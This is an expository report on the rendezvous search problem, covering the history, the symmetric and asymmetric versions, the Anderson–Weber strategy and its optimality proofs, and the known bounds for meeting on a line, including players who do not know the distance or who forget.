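# The rendezvous problem: how two people can meet without a prior plan

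## The question and its two versions

The rendezvous problem is how two people who have lost each other and cannot communicate can meet again in the shortest time on average. It belongs to game theory and operations research, the branch of mathematics that deals with planning and decisions. Weber gives an everyday example in *The Rendezvous Problem*, a web page on unsolved questions. Two friends become separated in a shopping mall, and each knows the other may be looking too. Each can wait or search. If both wait, they never meet, and if both search, they may keep missing each other, one entering a shop just after the other has left it. They would be sure to meet if one waited while the other went through every shop in turn, but they have no way of deciding who should do which.

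### How the question arose

Versions of the puzzle appeared before the mathematical theory. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about two parachutists who land in a field and want to find each other, which *Asymmetric Rendezvous on the Plane* (1998) describes as probably the first discussion of a rendezvous problem. In 1965 the statistician Frederick Mosteller posed "Quo Vadis", a puzzle about two strangers who want to meet in New York City, as Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm recount in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (2026).

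The mathematician Steve Alpern turned the puzzle into an optimisation problem on 26 July 1976, at the end of a seminar talk in Vienna on hide-and-seek games. Hardly anyone took it up at first. *Rendezvous Search*, Alpern's survey (2002), dates the start of serious attention to about 1990. In that year, Eddie Anderson and Richard Weber published a paper on meeting at one of several separate places, which included the strategy now named after them. In 1995 Alpern published a formal version for continuous space, in which the players walk at a limited speed instead of jumping from place to place.

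The standard book, Alpern and Gal's *The Theory of Search Games and Rendezvous* (published on the last day of 2002 and usually dated 2003), starts from classical search theory, where the target doesn't care whether it is found. A deposit of oil stays where it is, and a fox in a forest moves by some random rule. The book replaces this target with a second player who does care. In the first half, that player wants to stay hidden for as long as possible, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the second half, both players want to meet quickly, so they form a team with no opponent, and their only difficulty is coordination. This half covers rendezvous on networks, circles and lines, and in higher dimensions.

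### Alpern's two problems

Alpern closed the Vienna talk with two problems. The first is the astronaut problem, as stated in *Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search* (Alpern, 2013). Two astronauts land at the same moment on a small smooth sphere. They walk at the same speed and detect each other when they come within a given distance. What is the least expected meeting time they can guarantee, and what strategies achieve it? The sphere has no landmarks, and *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (Bonamy, Pilipczuk and Sereni, 2020) adds that the astronauts have no common orientation in space, so neither can propose "walk north".

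The second is the telephone problem. Two rooms each contain n telephones, scattered at random, and each telephone is wired to a different one in the other room. At each time step, the player in each room picks up one telephone and says "hello". The players want to minimise the time until they pick up connected telephones in the same step.

A pair of connected telephones works exactly like a meeting place, so the telephone problem is also the problem of meeting at one of n identical places when a player can reach any place from any other in one step. Alpern later restated it as a story about two friends who have agreed to have lunch at the Mozart Café in Vienna on 1 January 2000. At the airport, each learns that there are four cafés of that name. Each can visit one café a day, and if they miss each other, they try again the next day.

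### What the players know and what they lack

In the popular story, two people have a date in a huge park that neither has visited before. The problem is difficult even if they know the park, and the standard model assumes that they do. Alpern's survey places the players at random points in a "known dark region", where they know the shape and size but cannot see each other. In *Rendezvous on a planar lattice*, Alpern and Baston (2005) also let each player know the probabilities of the other's starting position. Still, neither player knows where the other actually is, and they have no common labelling, meaning names or features of places that both can recognise and refer to in the same way. With a common labelling, they could go to an agreed spot.

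Each friend can number the four cafés from 1 to 4 and keep that numbering for the whole search, but one friend's café 1 may be the other's café 3. The two numberings can match up in 24 ways, all equally likely in the model. Dani, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem*, justify this assumption by imagining an adversary who picks the worst matching. Even then, either friend can make every matching equally likely by shuffling the numbers before setting out.

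A friend who walks into a café either finds the other, which ends the search, or learns only that the other is not there. As Bonamy and colleagues point out, each friend therefore loses nothing by writing down an entire itinerary on the first morning.

### Strategies, averages and roles

A strategy is a complete plan for where a player goes at every step until the two meet. "Café 1 every day" and "cafés 1, 2, 3, 4, then start again" are both strategies. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses among courses of action with stated probabilities, for instance "toss a coin each morning, stay if it lands heads, and move on if it lands tails".

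The expected meeting time is the time until the players meet, averaged over the unknown starting positions or numberings and over the players' random choices. Suppose one friend stays in one café while the other visits all four in random order. They are equally likely to meet on day 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the expected meeting time is 2.5 days. The rendezvous value is the smallest expected meeting time that any permitted strategy can achieve.

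Published figures should be compared with care because authors start counting at different points. Anderson and Weber count the first random choice as step 1, as this report does. Cembrano and colleagues count it as step 0, so their averages are all lower by one. In *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3*, Weber (2009) puts the players at two different places before the count begins, so they can't meet by chance at the outset.

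The problem has two versions because the strategies allowed depend on whether the players could talk beforehand. In the asymmetric version, they may agree beforehand on different roles but not on a meeting place. One player can stay still while the other searches every place in turn, which is called the wait-for-mommy strategy after the advice parents give to children who might get lost. Bonamy and colleagues date the asymmetric version to 1995, but Anderson and Weber had already solved it for separate places in their 1990 paper.

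In the symmetric version, both players must follow the same instructions, though each makes their own random choices. Alpern illustrates this with two people who are separated without ever having discussed what to do, and who each open a copy of the same book on rendezvous and follow its instructions. In Weber's version, the book is *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, whose readers may belong to any species. An instruction such as "the older person waits and the younger one searches" is not allowed, because the two readers may not know which of them is older. Dani and colleagues mention a practical case in which two radio operators look for a shared frequency without knowing in advance who the other is.

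### Why the instructions must include chance

Suppose there are only two cafés, and the book's advice is to visit café 1 on the first day, café 2 on the second, and keep alternating. If the friends numbered the cafés the same way, they meet on the first day. If they numbered them in opposite ways, they swap cafés every day and never meet. Each case has probability one half, so the expected meeting time is infinite.

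A cleverer timetable doesn't help, because two players with identical fixed instructions go to the same *number* each day and meet only if that number stands for the same café in both numberings. If no number does, they never meet. This happens in 2 of the 6 possible matchings with three cafés and in 9 of 24 with four, and the share settles near 37 per cent (1/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms) as the number of cafés grows. The same failure occurs in continuous space. Two people on a circle who both set off to their own right at the same speed may be walking the same way round, in which case the distance between them never changes.

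The friends can avoid this trap by choosing at random. If each picks one of n cafés at random every day, they have a 1/n chance of meeting each day, and the expected meeting time is n days. With four cafés, that is four days, compared with 2.5 when the friends can assign roles. They must make their random choices independently. If the coin tosses were printed in the book, both friends would read the same tosses and the plan would again be a fixed timetable. Much of the later research concerns how far a mixed strategy can close the gap between these two averages. The Anderson–Weber strategy, in which each friend chooses at random between waiting and touring the cafés, closes part of it.

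### One choice or a continued search

Alpern regards Schelling's work on meeting places as a precursor of rendezvous search, not an example of it. Schelling's players each choose once and either meet or fail, whereas players in rendezvous search keep trying until they meet.

The difference is large when the places are identical. If the two friends have only one day, their probability of meeting is one in four whatever they do, because the random matching of their numberings makes every pair of choices equally good. Schelling's question becomes interesting only when some place stands out as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it obvious too.

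If the friends have four days, the probability, judged in advance, that they are in the same café on any particular day is still one in four, whatever their strategy. The strategy changes how much these four chances overlap, meaning how likely the friends are to coincide on more than one day. If each returns to the same café every day, they coincide either every day or never, so the probability of meeting stays at 25 per cent. If both make a fresh random choice each day, they may still coincide more than once, and the probability of having met by the fourth day is about 68 per cent. If one waits in the same café and the other visits a different one each day, they coincide on exactly one day and are certain to meet.

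The continued search makes the idealised assumption that players never give up, whereas someone who has waited for hours may conclude that the other person is not coming. Alpern lists this among the open problems and suggests a version in which a player may stop but then incurs a fixed penalty for failing to meet.

### The sphere and the circle today

The astronaut problem is still unsolved. Alpern knew of no significant progress on it in 2013, and Cembrano and colleagues said the same in 2026. Alpern also proposed an easier variant in which the sphere spins, which distinguishes its two poles from other points. Alternating randomly between the poles seems sensible, but nobody has worked out how long an astronaut should wait at one pole before leaving for the other. The symmetric problem is hard even in one dimension. *Oblivious Self-Distance Symmetric Rendezvous on the Integer Line* (Georgiou,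 Gravel and colleagues, 2026) describes the exact best average for an infinite straight line as unknown.

In the circle version, two players start at random points, have no common sense of direction, and walk at the same speed. Alpern conjectures that each player should toss a coin to choose a direction, walk halfway round, and repeat this until they meet. This strategy is called "cohato", short for "coin half tour".

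Its average meeting time is three quarters of the time it takes to walk a full lap. In each half tour, the players choose opposite directions with probability one half, in which case they meet before it ends. Otherwise they walk the same way and stay the same distance apart. On average, they spend one half tour walking the same way before they choose opposite directions, which adds half a lap. In the half tour when they meet, the gap between them is equally likely to have any length up to a full lap, and they close it at double speed, which takes a quarter of a lap on average. If the players could agree on roles, one could stand still while the other walked round, and they would meet after half a lap on average.

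Nobody has shown that three quarters is the best possible. Dani and colleagues proved a limit on how reliable any symmetric strategy can be. They cut the circle into six equal sectors and look at the players only at intervals just long enough to cross one sector. Between two looks, a player can have done one of three things: moved one sector forward, moved one back, or stayed. Because both players draw from the same instructions, the probability that they trace the same pattern over k looks is at least 1 in 3 to the power k. If they also started two or three sectors apart, which happens half the time, they have not met. After one full lap, or six looks, every symmetric strategy fails at least 1 time in 1,458. Alpern's half tours fail one time in four over the same lap. The theorem rules out any strategy that makes a meeting nearly certain within a fixed number of laps, but it is much too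 weak to settle the best possible average. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved or refuted the circle conjecture.

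## Identical places: what has been proved

### When the players can agree on roles

In the asymmetric version with n identical places, wait-for-mommy takes (n+1)/2 steps on average. Anderson and Weber (1990), in *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, proved that no other pair of strategies has a lower average. Dani and colleagues give the argument in a few lines.

The players coincide at any given step with probability 1/n, so they have met by step k with probability at most k/n and are still apart with probability at least 1 − k/n. The average waiting time is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, ..., of the probability that the wait lasts longer than k steps. With four places, this sum is at least 1 + 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.5, and with n places it is at least (n+1)/2. Wait-for-mommy achieves this lower bound because its players coincide exactly once in n steps.

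The limit also applies to the symmetric version, but nobody expects to reach it there. Independent random choices take n steps on average, about twice the limit.

### The Anderson–Weber strategy

Anderson and Weber found a symmetric strategy whose average falls between these two. Each player picks a place at random for step 1 and treats it as home. If they don't meet in step 1, they divide the remaining time into blocks of n−1 steps. For each block, each player independently chooses either to stay at home throughout or to tour the other n−1 places in random order.

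If one stays and the other tours, they are playing wait-for-mommy and are certain to meet within the block. If both stay, they cannot meet during the block. If both tour, they may meet at one of the n−2 places that are home to neither.

With three places, the best staying probability is 1/3, and each block has two steps. Let t be the average time still needed after a failed first step.

- Both players stay with probability 1/9. They use up two steps and are back where they started, so the average is 2 + t.
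- One stays and the other tours with probability 4/9. They meet at the first or second step of the block with equal probability, which takes 3/2 steps on average.
- Both tour with probability 4/9. They can meet only at the one place that is home to neither, and they reach it at the same step half the time. The average is half of 3/2 plus half of 2 + t, which is 7/4 + t/2.

Together, these cases give t = (1/9)(2 + t) + (4/9)(3/2) + (4/9)(7/4 + t/2), so t = 5/2. The players need this extra time only if they miss each other at step 1, which happens with probability 2/3, so the overall average is 1 + (2/3)(5/2) = 8/3 steps.

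The average meeting time depends a good deal on the probability of staying. It rises to 2.8 steps if the players are equally likely to stay or tour, and to 3.33 if they always tour, which is worse than choosing a place at random every time.

| Number of places | Wait-for-mommy | Anderson–Weber | Best staying probability | Random choice at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
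| 3 | 2 | 2.667 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5685 | 0.322 | 4 |
| Large n | 0.5n | 0.829n | 0.2475 | n |

With many places, two touring players miss each other for a whole block with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Two players who both stay are certain to miss each other, so touring is the safer choice. If θ is the staying probability and t is now measured in multiples of n, the equation becomes t = θ²(1 + t) + θ(1−θ) + (1−θ)²(1 − 1/e + t/e). The lowest value of t is about 0.829, at θ ≈ 0.2475. The players then take different roles in 37 per cent of blocks, both tour in 57 per cent and both stay in 6 per cent.

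### Proofs for two and three places

With two places, the Anderson–Weber strategy is to toss a fair coin before each step to decide whether to stay or switch. No strategy gives a shorter average meeting time. If the players miss each other at the first step, they are in different places and remain apart until their choices differ. Over the next k−1 steps, there are 2^(k−1) possible sequences of "stay" and "switch". Two players who draw independently from the same instructions pick the same sequence with probability at least 1/2^(k−1). The probability is lowest when all sequences are equally likely. Since the players miss each other at step 1 half the time, they are still apart after k steps with probability at least 1/2^k. The average meeting time is therefore at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 steps.

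This argument fails for three places, because players can make different choices and still miss each other. Anderson and Weber correctly gave 8/3 as the best average, but their proof contained an error. According to Weber's notes on the paper, a correct proof took 15 years to find. Weber put that proof online in November 2006 and published it in a journal in 2012.

In the version titled *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (2009), Weber first stops the game after k steps, counted from the players' first miss. With k = 2, each player has nine possible paths. A nine-by-nine table lists the meeting time for every pair of paths, or 3 if the players don't meet within the two steps. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each path, and its average meeting time is the average of the table's entries, weighted by the probability of each pair.

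Both players must use the same probabilities, so this average is a quadratic function of them. It has many false minima, which are strategies that no small change can improve, although a very different strategy is better. Choosing at random at every step is one of them. A computer search can easily get stuck at a false minimum, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the true minimum of such a function.

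Weber avoided this problem by replacing the table with one in which some entries are lower and none are higher. The new table is also positive semidefinite, which means that its quadratic function never curves downwards in any direction, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Because probabilities are never negative, lowering the entries cannot raise the average for any strategy. If the new table's minimum is as high as the Anderson–Weber average, no strategy can do better in the original game.

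For k = 2, it is enough to change one entry in each row from 1 to 0. A meeting time of 0 is impossible in the game, but the new table only needs to have no entry larger than the true one. Every row now adds up to 18. If a player gives all nine paths equal probability, the average is 18/9 = 2, which is the minimum. The Anderson–Weber strategy also averages exactly 2 when the wait is cut off in this way, so it is optimal for k = 2.

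The hard part was finding a suitable table for every k. Numerical optimisation gave decimals such as 2.40740740, but a proof needed the exact value, 65/27. Weber then found a way to compute with exact fractions, which settled every case up to k = 8. The solutions showed no obvious pattern, and k = 2 alone had 12 basic solutions. The rule that worked builds each table from the previous one, with a coefficient that changes at every stage. As k increases, the minimum rises towards 5/2, the value of t in the calculation above.

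The proof shows that the Anderson–Weber strategy has the lowest average meeting time no matter when the game is cut off. But the strategy doesn't give players the best chance of meeting by every deadline. Four steps after the first miss, players who use it have a 1/9 chance of still being apart, and Weber mentions another strategy that reduces this to 1/10.

### Four or more places

Anderson and Weber suspected, for no particular reason, that their strategy might not be optimal for more than three places. Junjie Fan, Weber's doctoral student, found a better strategy for four places arranged in a circle when both players know which way is clockwise. Fan still believed the Anderson–Weber strategy was optimal when the players don't know this, and Weber was inclined to agree.

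Weber then found a counterexample, published as *The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4* (2009). With four places, there are six possible tours of the three places away from home. In the Anderson–Weber strategy, a player picks one of the six at random for each tour, regardless of earlier choices. Weber improved on this by making later tours depend on earlier ones. The first two are still random, but the third and fourth are chosen so that all four tours are different two-thirds of the time, compared with 28 per cent for independent choices. Otherwise, three are the same and one is different.

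To check the gain, Weber let the strategy restart after 12 steps and computed the result for every pair of the 1,585 paths a player might follow. The average meeting time fell by 0.000147 steps for players who start apart. When step 1 is included, the gain is about 0.00011 steps out of 3.5685.

Cembrano and colleagues found a larger gain in 2026 and extended the result to every finite number of places from four upwards. Their players stay or tour with the usual probabilities, but group the blocks in threes. A player who has toured in the first two blocks and is about to tour again in the third follows a new rule. If the first two tours began at the same place, the third must begin there too; otherwise, it must begin somewhere different from both. The rest of the tour is random, and after the third block the player forgets the past and starts again. The rule needs at least three places away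 from home, so it cannot work with fewer than four in all.

The rule repeats the choice between waiting and searching on a larger scale. Suppose the players' homes are places 1 and 2. The first player begins all three tours at place 3, while the second begins one tour at each of places 1, 3 and 4. If they haven't already met, they will meet at place 3 at the start of one of these tours. In effect, the first player waits there while the second searches one place per block. Independent tours produce this combination less often, because two of the three tours often begin at the same place and the third somewhere else.

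For four places, the new rule lowers the average by about 0.0009 steps, from 3.5685 to 3.5676. If each step takes a day, as in the café story, the friends save about 80 seconds on average. The gain is small because the rule makes a difference only if both players tour three times in a row and miss each other the first two times. This happens in about 2.4 per cent of the three-block groups. For five places, the proven gain is at least 0.00069 steps.

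Weber had found no benefit from linking only three tours, but that calculation used whole tours and ignored when the players met within a tour. With four places, the 2026 gain comes entirely from meeting earlier within a tour. The probability of meeting within three blocks doesn't change, but when both players have toured three times and first meet on the third tour, they meet about a tenth of a step earlier on average. With five or more places, they are also more likely to meet within the three blocks.

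These results don't settle Anderson and Weber's conjecture that no symmetric strategy can bring the average below about 0.829n in the limit of large n. The new strategy has the same limit, because the first place becomes a smaller part of a tour as n grows and the benefit of coordinating first places vanishes. Refuting the conjecture would require strategies that save a fixed fraction of n however large n becomes. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have found any or proved that none exist. Even the best strategy for four places remains unknown. Weber also points out that nobody has proved the seemingly obvious claim that the best average always increases with the number of places.

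### How much symmetry must cost

The best average for large n could still be well below 0.829n, but Dani and colleagues proved that it cannot be less than about 0.639n. They also showed that, for large n and any deadline up to n steps, players have the best chance of meeting in time if each chooses once at random whether to stay or tour. For a deadline of n steps, the best probability of staying is about 0.27, and the players still fail to meet 27 per cent of the time.

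Adding up the smallest possible failure probabilities for all deadlines up to n shows that the average meeting time is at least 0.603n. Including later steps raises this bound to 0.639n, because the failure probability can fall by at most 1/n per step. No single strategy is likely to achieve this bound, because the best staying probability depends on the deadline. For a deadline of n/2, it is only about 0.18.

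Bonamy and colleagues proved a much weaker bound, but it holds for every n from 2 upwards, while the 0.639n figure has an error that disappears only as n grows. They showed that symmetry always adds at least n/2^36 steps to the asymmetric average of (n+1)/2, or about one step for every 69 billion places. They wrote that they knew of no earlier bound for large n that separated the two versions, but Dani and colleagues had published theirs four years before.

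Their proof shows why symmetry delays the meeting. They call an itinerary passive if it visits at most half the places in the first n steps, and active if it visits more. Two players following the same instructions end up with itineraries of the same type at least half the time. If they carried on for n steps even after meeting, they would coincide about once on average. But when their itineraries are of the same type, the number of meetings varies. Sometimes they coincide more than once, so at other times they don't coincide at all, and this raises the average time to meet.

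### Meeting by a deadline

Under the Anderson–Weber strategy, about 0.5 per cent of pairs still have not met after four blocks, or roughly 4n steps, however large n is. Dani and colleagues expected every symmetric strategy to have a fixed risk of failure like this, but they found one whose failure probability within 4n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Their strategy uses what they call a rendezvous code, a collection of itineraries in which any two contain a complete wait-for-mommy search. For a home and four other places, they number 16 steps from 0 to 15 and write each number with four binary digits. Each digit position defines one itinerary, in which the player waits at home when that digit is 0 and visits another place when it is 1. For any two itineraries, the first player is away while the second is at home at four steps, and the visits are ordered so that the first player goes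 to each of the four other places exactly once during those steps. At another four steps, the roles are reversed.

Each player picks an itinerary at random. They are certain to meet if they pick different ones, and they may meet even if they pick the same one. The risk of picking the same one falls very slowly as the number of places, n, grows, because there are only about log₂ n + 2 itineraries. With about 1,000 places there are 12, and the players fail to meet about 3 per cent of the time, which is worse than with the Anderson–Weber strategy. By the same arithmetic, the code becomes more reliable than that strategy only above roughly 10^20 places. It is also slower on average, taking 1.057n steps when its steps are shuffled, or 0.968n in an improved form.

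Dani and colleagues also proved that no multiple of n smaller than 4n is enough. Suppose each player waits at a particular step with probability w. The chance that the first player waits while the second searches is w(1−w), which is never more than 1/4. The players need about n such steps for a complete wait-for-mommy search, so they need about 4n steps in all. For any smaller multiple of n, the failure probability stays above some fixed level as n grows, though the guaranteed level can be tiny (about 7 in a million for 3n steps).

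Extra structure or information can make the task much easier. Dani and colleagues consider a ring of n places, where n is prime and a player can jump up to k places in either direction. Each player picks a jump length and direction at random and repeats that jump at every step. They are certain to meet within n steps unless both end up moving round the ring at the same speed in the same direction. If k is 10, they fail at most one time in 21. Weber's notes on Anderson and Weber's paper describe a variation in which players can leave messages in the places they visit. A simple "I was here" reduces the average meeting time from a multiple of n to a multiple of the square root of n, and more complicated messages cannot improve on that rate.

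## Two people on a line: exact and computed results

When the meeting places are separate, a player can reach any of them in one step. On a line the players have to walk, so distance and wrong turns matter. In the standard model, two players start 2 units apart on an endless straight line. Each can walk up to one unit of distance per unit of time, and they notice each other only when they meet. Both know the distance between them, but neither knows whether the other is ahead or behind, and they have no shared sense of left and right.

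Each player calls the direction they happen to face "forward". This gives four equally likely cases: the players face each other, face away from each other, both face left or both face right. If they knew where to go, they would meet after 1 unit of time.

### One player searches and the other nearly waits

Suppose first that the players can agree on roles. One stands still while the other walks 2 units in one direction and, if nobody is there, turns round and walks 4 units back. They meet at time 2 or time 6, so the average is 4. Having one player wait while the other searches is the best possible strategy with separate places, but Shmuel Gal proved in *Rendezvous Search on the Line* (1999) that on a line it is never optimal for one player to stand still for the whole search.

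Leone and Alpern (2016), in *Search-and-Rescue Rendezvous*, explain that the waiting player should instead walk one unit out and one unit back, because the searcher cannot arrive before time 2. If the player walks towards the searcher, they meet at time 1. If not, the player is back at the starting point at time 2, just as the searcher gets there.

If nobody arrives at time 2, the searcher must have gone the wrong way and is now 4 units from the partner's starting point. The partner therefore has time for a longer trip, 2 units out and 2 back. The searcher goes forward 2 and back 4, as before. The table shows the four cases, with the searcher starting at 0 and facing right.

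| Partner starts at | Partner faces | They meet at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | right | 0 | 4 |
| −2 | left | −2 | 6 |

The average is (1 + 2 + 4 + 6)/4 = 3.25. Alpern and Gal published this solution in 1995 and proved that no pair of strategies has a lower average. For a starting distance D, the average is 13D/8.

An exact answer is possible because there is only a finite list of paths to compare: in the best pair of strategies, both players walk at full speed and turn only at moments when they would meet in one of the four cases. Suppose a player took longer than necessary to reach one of these meeting points. By walking straight there, the player could arrive early, go a little way towards the other player, and return in time to carry on as planned. That would bring one possible meeting forward and delay none of the others.

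Leone and Alpern used the same reasoning for a rescue in which one player is lost and the other carries something useful, such as water. The search ends when they meet or when the lost player finds a bottle that the rescuer left on the line. With a starting distance of 2, the rescuer should drop the bottle after half a unit of time, which cuts the average search time from 3.25 to about 2.625.

### Alpern's rule: one forward, two back

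If both players must follow the same instructions, they have to choose their directions at random, as on the circle.

*Symmetric Rendezvous With Advice* (Georgiou, Griffiths and Yakubov, 2018) starts with the simplest rule, in which each player tosses a coin to choose a direction, walks one unit, comes back, and repeats. The players meet only if they set out towards each other, which happens with probability 1/4 in each round, and the average time to meet is 7 time units.

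Alpern's 1995 rule adds one unit to each round. A player tosses a coin to choose which direction is forward, walks one unit forward and two units back, and then tosses again.

- With probability 1/4, the players set out towards each other and meet at time 1.
- With probability 1/4, they set out in opposite directions, away from each other. They are 4 units apart at time 1, then turn round and meet at time 3.
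- With probability 1/2, they set out in the same direction. At time 3 they are still 2 units apart and start again.

If T is the average meeting time, then T = (1/4)(1) + (1/4)(3) + (1/2)(3 + T), so T = 5. No other rule that repeats a three-unit round does better. Alpern at first conjectured that no rule of any length could do better.

Alpern's rule is weak in the half of all rounds in which both players face the same way, because they can meet in such a round only if they follow different patterns. Suppose both face right, and the player behind goes two units forward while the one in front goes one forward and one back. They meet at time 2. But if the players face away from each other, the same two walks leave them 4 units apart at time 2, so they cannot meet before time 4, whereas under Alpern's rule they would meet at time 3. A good strategy has to balance the earlier meeting in the first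 case against the delay in the second by choosing among several longer patterns with the right probabilities.

Alpern (2007) lists some of the patterns that later researchers tried in *Rendezvous Search with Revealed Information*. In 1995, Anderson and Essegaier mixed four patterns of five or six moves, such as two forward and three back, and reduced the average to 4.5678. Baston reached 4.4182 in 1999 with patterns of up to nine moves, and Uthaisombut reached 4.3931 in 2006. Han, Du and colleagues (2008) set the current record of 4.2574 in *Improved bounds for the symmetric rendezvous search problem on the line*.

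### How the bounds work

Players lose nothing by walking at full speed and turning only at whole units of time. So a strategy is a random sequence of forward and backward moves, which makes the problem suitable for a computer.

To find a good strategy, Han and colleagues let the players repeat blocks of up to 15 moves. If every failed block leaves the players 2 units apart, the average meeting time is the average time they spend in a block divided by the probability that they meet in it. For Alpern's rule, this is 2.5 divided by 0.5, or 5. The computer adjusts the probabilities of the move patterns to make this ratio as small as it can.

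As with identical places, the computer search may stop at a local minimum and miss a better strategy. But any strategy it finds is usable, and anyone can check its average. Therefore, 4.2574 is a reliable upper bound on the best possible average.

A lower bound must hold for every strategy. The method is to help the players and show that they still need at least a certain time to meet. Suppose both players can tell left from right, but neither knows which of them is on the left, and let c be their lowest possible average meeting time. After one move, an umpire tells them whether they went the same way.

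If both players went the same way, they are still 2 units apart and know no more than at the start, so their average meeting time is 1 + c. If they went different ways, half the time they have already met at time 1. Otherwise they are 4 units apart, the umpire tells each where the other is, and they meet at time 3. The average for different ways is therefore 2. Since 1 + c is larger than 2, the players want to go different ways as often as possible, so they choose left and right with equal probability. Their average with the umpire's help is then (1/2)(1 + c) + (1/2)(2), or 1.5 + c/2. Help cannot make the search longer, so c is at least 1.5 + c/2, which means c is at least 3. Players without a shared left and right can't do better than players who have one, so the same bound applies to them.

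The lower bound improves if the umpire waits longer before helping. Han and colleagues obtained 3.5869 with three moves and 4.1520 with seven. But the number of patterns roughly doubles with each extra move, and the function they had to minimise has false minima. A false minimum can't be used as a lower bound, because another strategy might give a smaller value. They therefore replaced the problem with an easier one, a semidefinite relaxation, much as Weber did for three identical places. Weber's easier problem had exactly the same minimum as the original, but on the line there is still a gap between the two.

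Some of that gap may come from giving the players a shared left and right. Most researchers think this makes no difference to the best average, but for the line that is still a conjecture. Weber proved the equivalent result for three places, where knowing which way is clockwise does not help. If the first round of Alpern's rule fails, the players know that they both called the same direction forward, so they now share a direction. If a shared direction does help, they should use it from then on instead of tossing a new coin.

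### What the bounds settle

When both players follow the same instructions, the best average meeting time lies between 4.1520 and 4.2574, a range of about 2.5 per cent. Papers by Cembrano and colleagues and by Georgiou and colleagues still gave these limits in 2026. Players who agree on roles can average 3.25, so following the same instructions takes between 28 and 31 per cent longer.

The bounds don't identify the best strategy. Han and colleagues conjectured that the best average is 4.25, because their computed averages seemed to approach that number. Both bounds are consistent with 4.25, but the numerical trend doesn't prove it. Longer blocks could bring the upper bound closer to 4.25 without ruling out a lower average. Alpern proved that a best strategy exists, but it may not consist of repeated blocks. Georgiou and colleagues think it probably needs an unlimited number of patterns.

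Alpern's 2013 list of open problems gives a narrower range, from 2.091 to 2.1287. These figures are multiples of the starting distance (the same list gives the average for Alpern's own rule as 5/2), so for players who start 2 units apart they become 4.182 and 4.2574. The upper figure agrees with Han and colleagues, but the lower one exceeds their 4.1520. Alpern's list doesn't include a calculation for 4.182, so 4.1520 is the safer figure. The 4.182 may come from combining two methods, because Alpern pointed out in 2007 that the bounds of Han and colleagues would rise if they were used in a scheme in which the umpire reveals less.

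### When the distance is unknown

Players who don't know how far apart they are cannot tell when they have walked far enough in one direction. Researchers measure strategies for this problem by a competitive ratio, the average meeting time divided by half the starting distance, which is the time the players would need if they walked straight towards each other. The ratio has to hold for every starting distance. When the players know the distance, the best known symmetric strategy has a ratio of 4.2574.

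The usual approach is to search back and forth over a growing stretch of line. *Symmetric Rendezvous Search on the Line with an Unknown Initial Distance*, by Ozsoyeller, Beveridge and Isler, gives a strategy in which each player tosses a coin at the start of a round to decide whether to go right and then left or left and then right. Each trip reaches further than the last. Once the trips are long enough, the players have an even chance of meeting in every round.

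The trips must not grow too fast. A lone searcher looking for a motionless target can safely double the reach of each trip. If two players did this, each round of two trips would last four times as long as the one before, but the chance that they were still apart would only halve, so the average meeting time would be infinite. Ozsoyeller and colleagues therefore increase the reach by only about 20 per cent per trip. Their ratio is 24.843, slightly better than the 26.650 that Baston and Gal achieved in 1998.

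Klimm, Sagnol and colleagues (2022), in *Competitive Strategies for Symmetric Rendezvous on the Line*, reduced the competitive ratio to 13.926, which is still the best known. Slides from an earlier stage of their work, COGA Research Seminar's *Improved Bounds on the Competitive Ratio for Symmetric Rendezvous-on-the-Line* (2020), describe a strategy in which a player walks out and back repeatedly, going 16 per cent further each time and switching sides with probability 0.6. Its ratio is 26.33. Letting each choice depend on the previous five, and bending the path outwards between two visits to the same side, reduced the ratio to 17.48.

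For players who can agree on roles, Cembrano and colleagues give a ratio of 11.028 and mention a conjecture that it is the best possible. The conjecture seems to apply only to players who follow fixed paths, because random choices can give a lower ratio on average. A lone searcher who chooses the length of the trips at random can find a motionless target in 4.591 times its distance on average. If one player waits while the other searches this way, the average ratio to half the distance between them is twice that, or 9.182.

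The best known symmetric average more than triples, from 4.2574 to 13.926 times half the distance, when the players don't know the distance. Nobody has shown that an increase this large is unavoidable. The only lower bound Georgiou and colleagues give for the unknown distance is 4.152, which comes from the easier problem where the players know the distance.

### When the players forget

Georgiou and colleagues instead studied players who don't remember the path they took or how long they have been walking. The players move one unit at a time and know only their distance and direction from their own starting point. A strategy gives, for each distance from the starting point, the probability that the player's next step is outwards rather than back. At the starting point, the player tosses a fair coin to choose a direction.

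For forgetful players who start 2 units apart, the best average meeting time is about 6.467, compared with at most 4.2574 for players with full memory. Walking one unit out and one back needs no memory, and its average of 7 is not much worse than 6.467. Alpern's rule does need memory, because a player who has gone one unit out and come back must continue past the starting point in the same direction, and a forgetful player at the starting point no longer knows which direction that was.

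The figure of 6.467 is exact, unlike those for the standard problem. Georgiou and colleagues computed an upper bound from strategies in which players stay within a certain distance of their starting points, and a lower bound from a version that gives the players extra information. The two bounds are equal for a starting distance of 2. For even distances from 4 to 12, the computer kept finding the same kind of strategy, but the researchers have not proved that it is the best.

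The extra time that forgetful players need grows quickly with their starting distance. Players with full memory who start twice as far apart can make every move twice as long, so their average meeting time only doubles. Forgetful players can't do this because they can't keep track of a long move while making it. If they always walked outwards they might never come back, so they have to mix outward and backward steps, and they end up wandering. A random walk typically takes about d² steps to get d units away, and Georgiou and colleagues proved that the best average meeting time for forgetful players also grows with the square of the starting distance. At a starting distance of 12, players with full memory can average about 25.5, while the best strategy found for forgetful players is only guaranteed to average less than 282.

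For players without memory, not knowing the distance adds little to this growth. For any power above 2, however close, Georgiou and colleagues constructed a single strategy that works at every starting distance and whose average grows no faster than that power of the distance.

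## Places that can be told apart: focal points in theory and experiment

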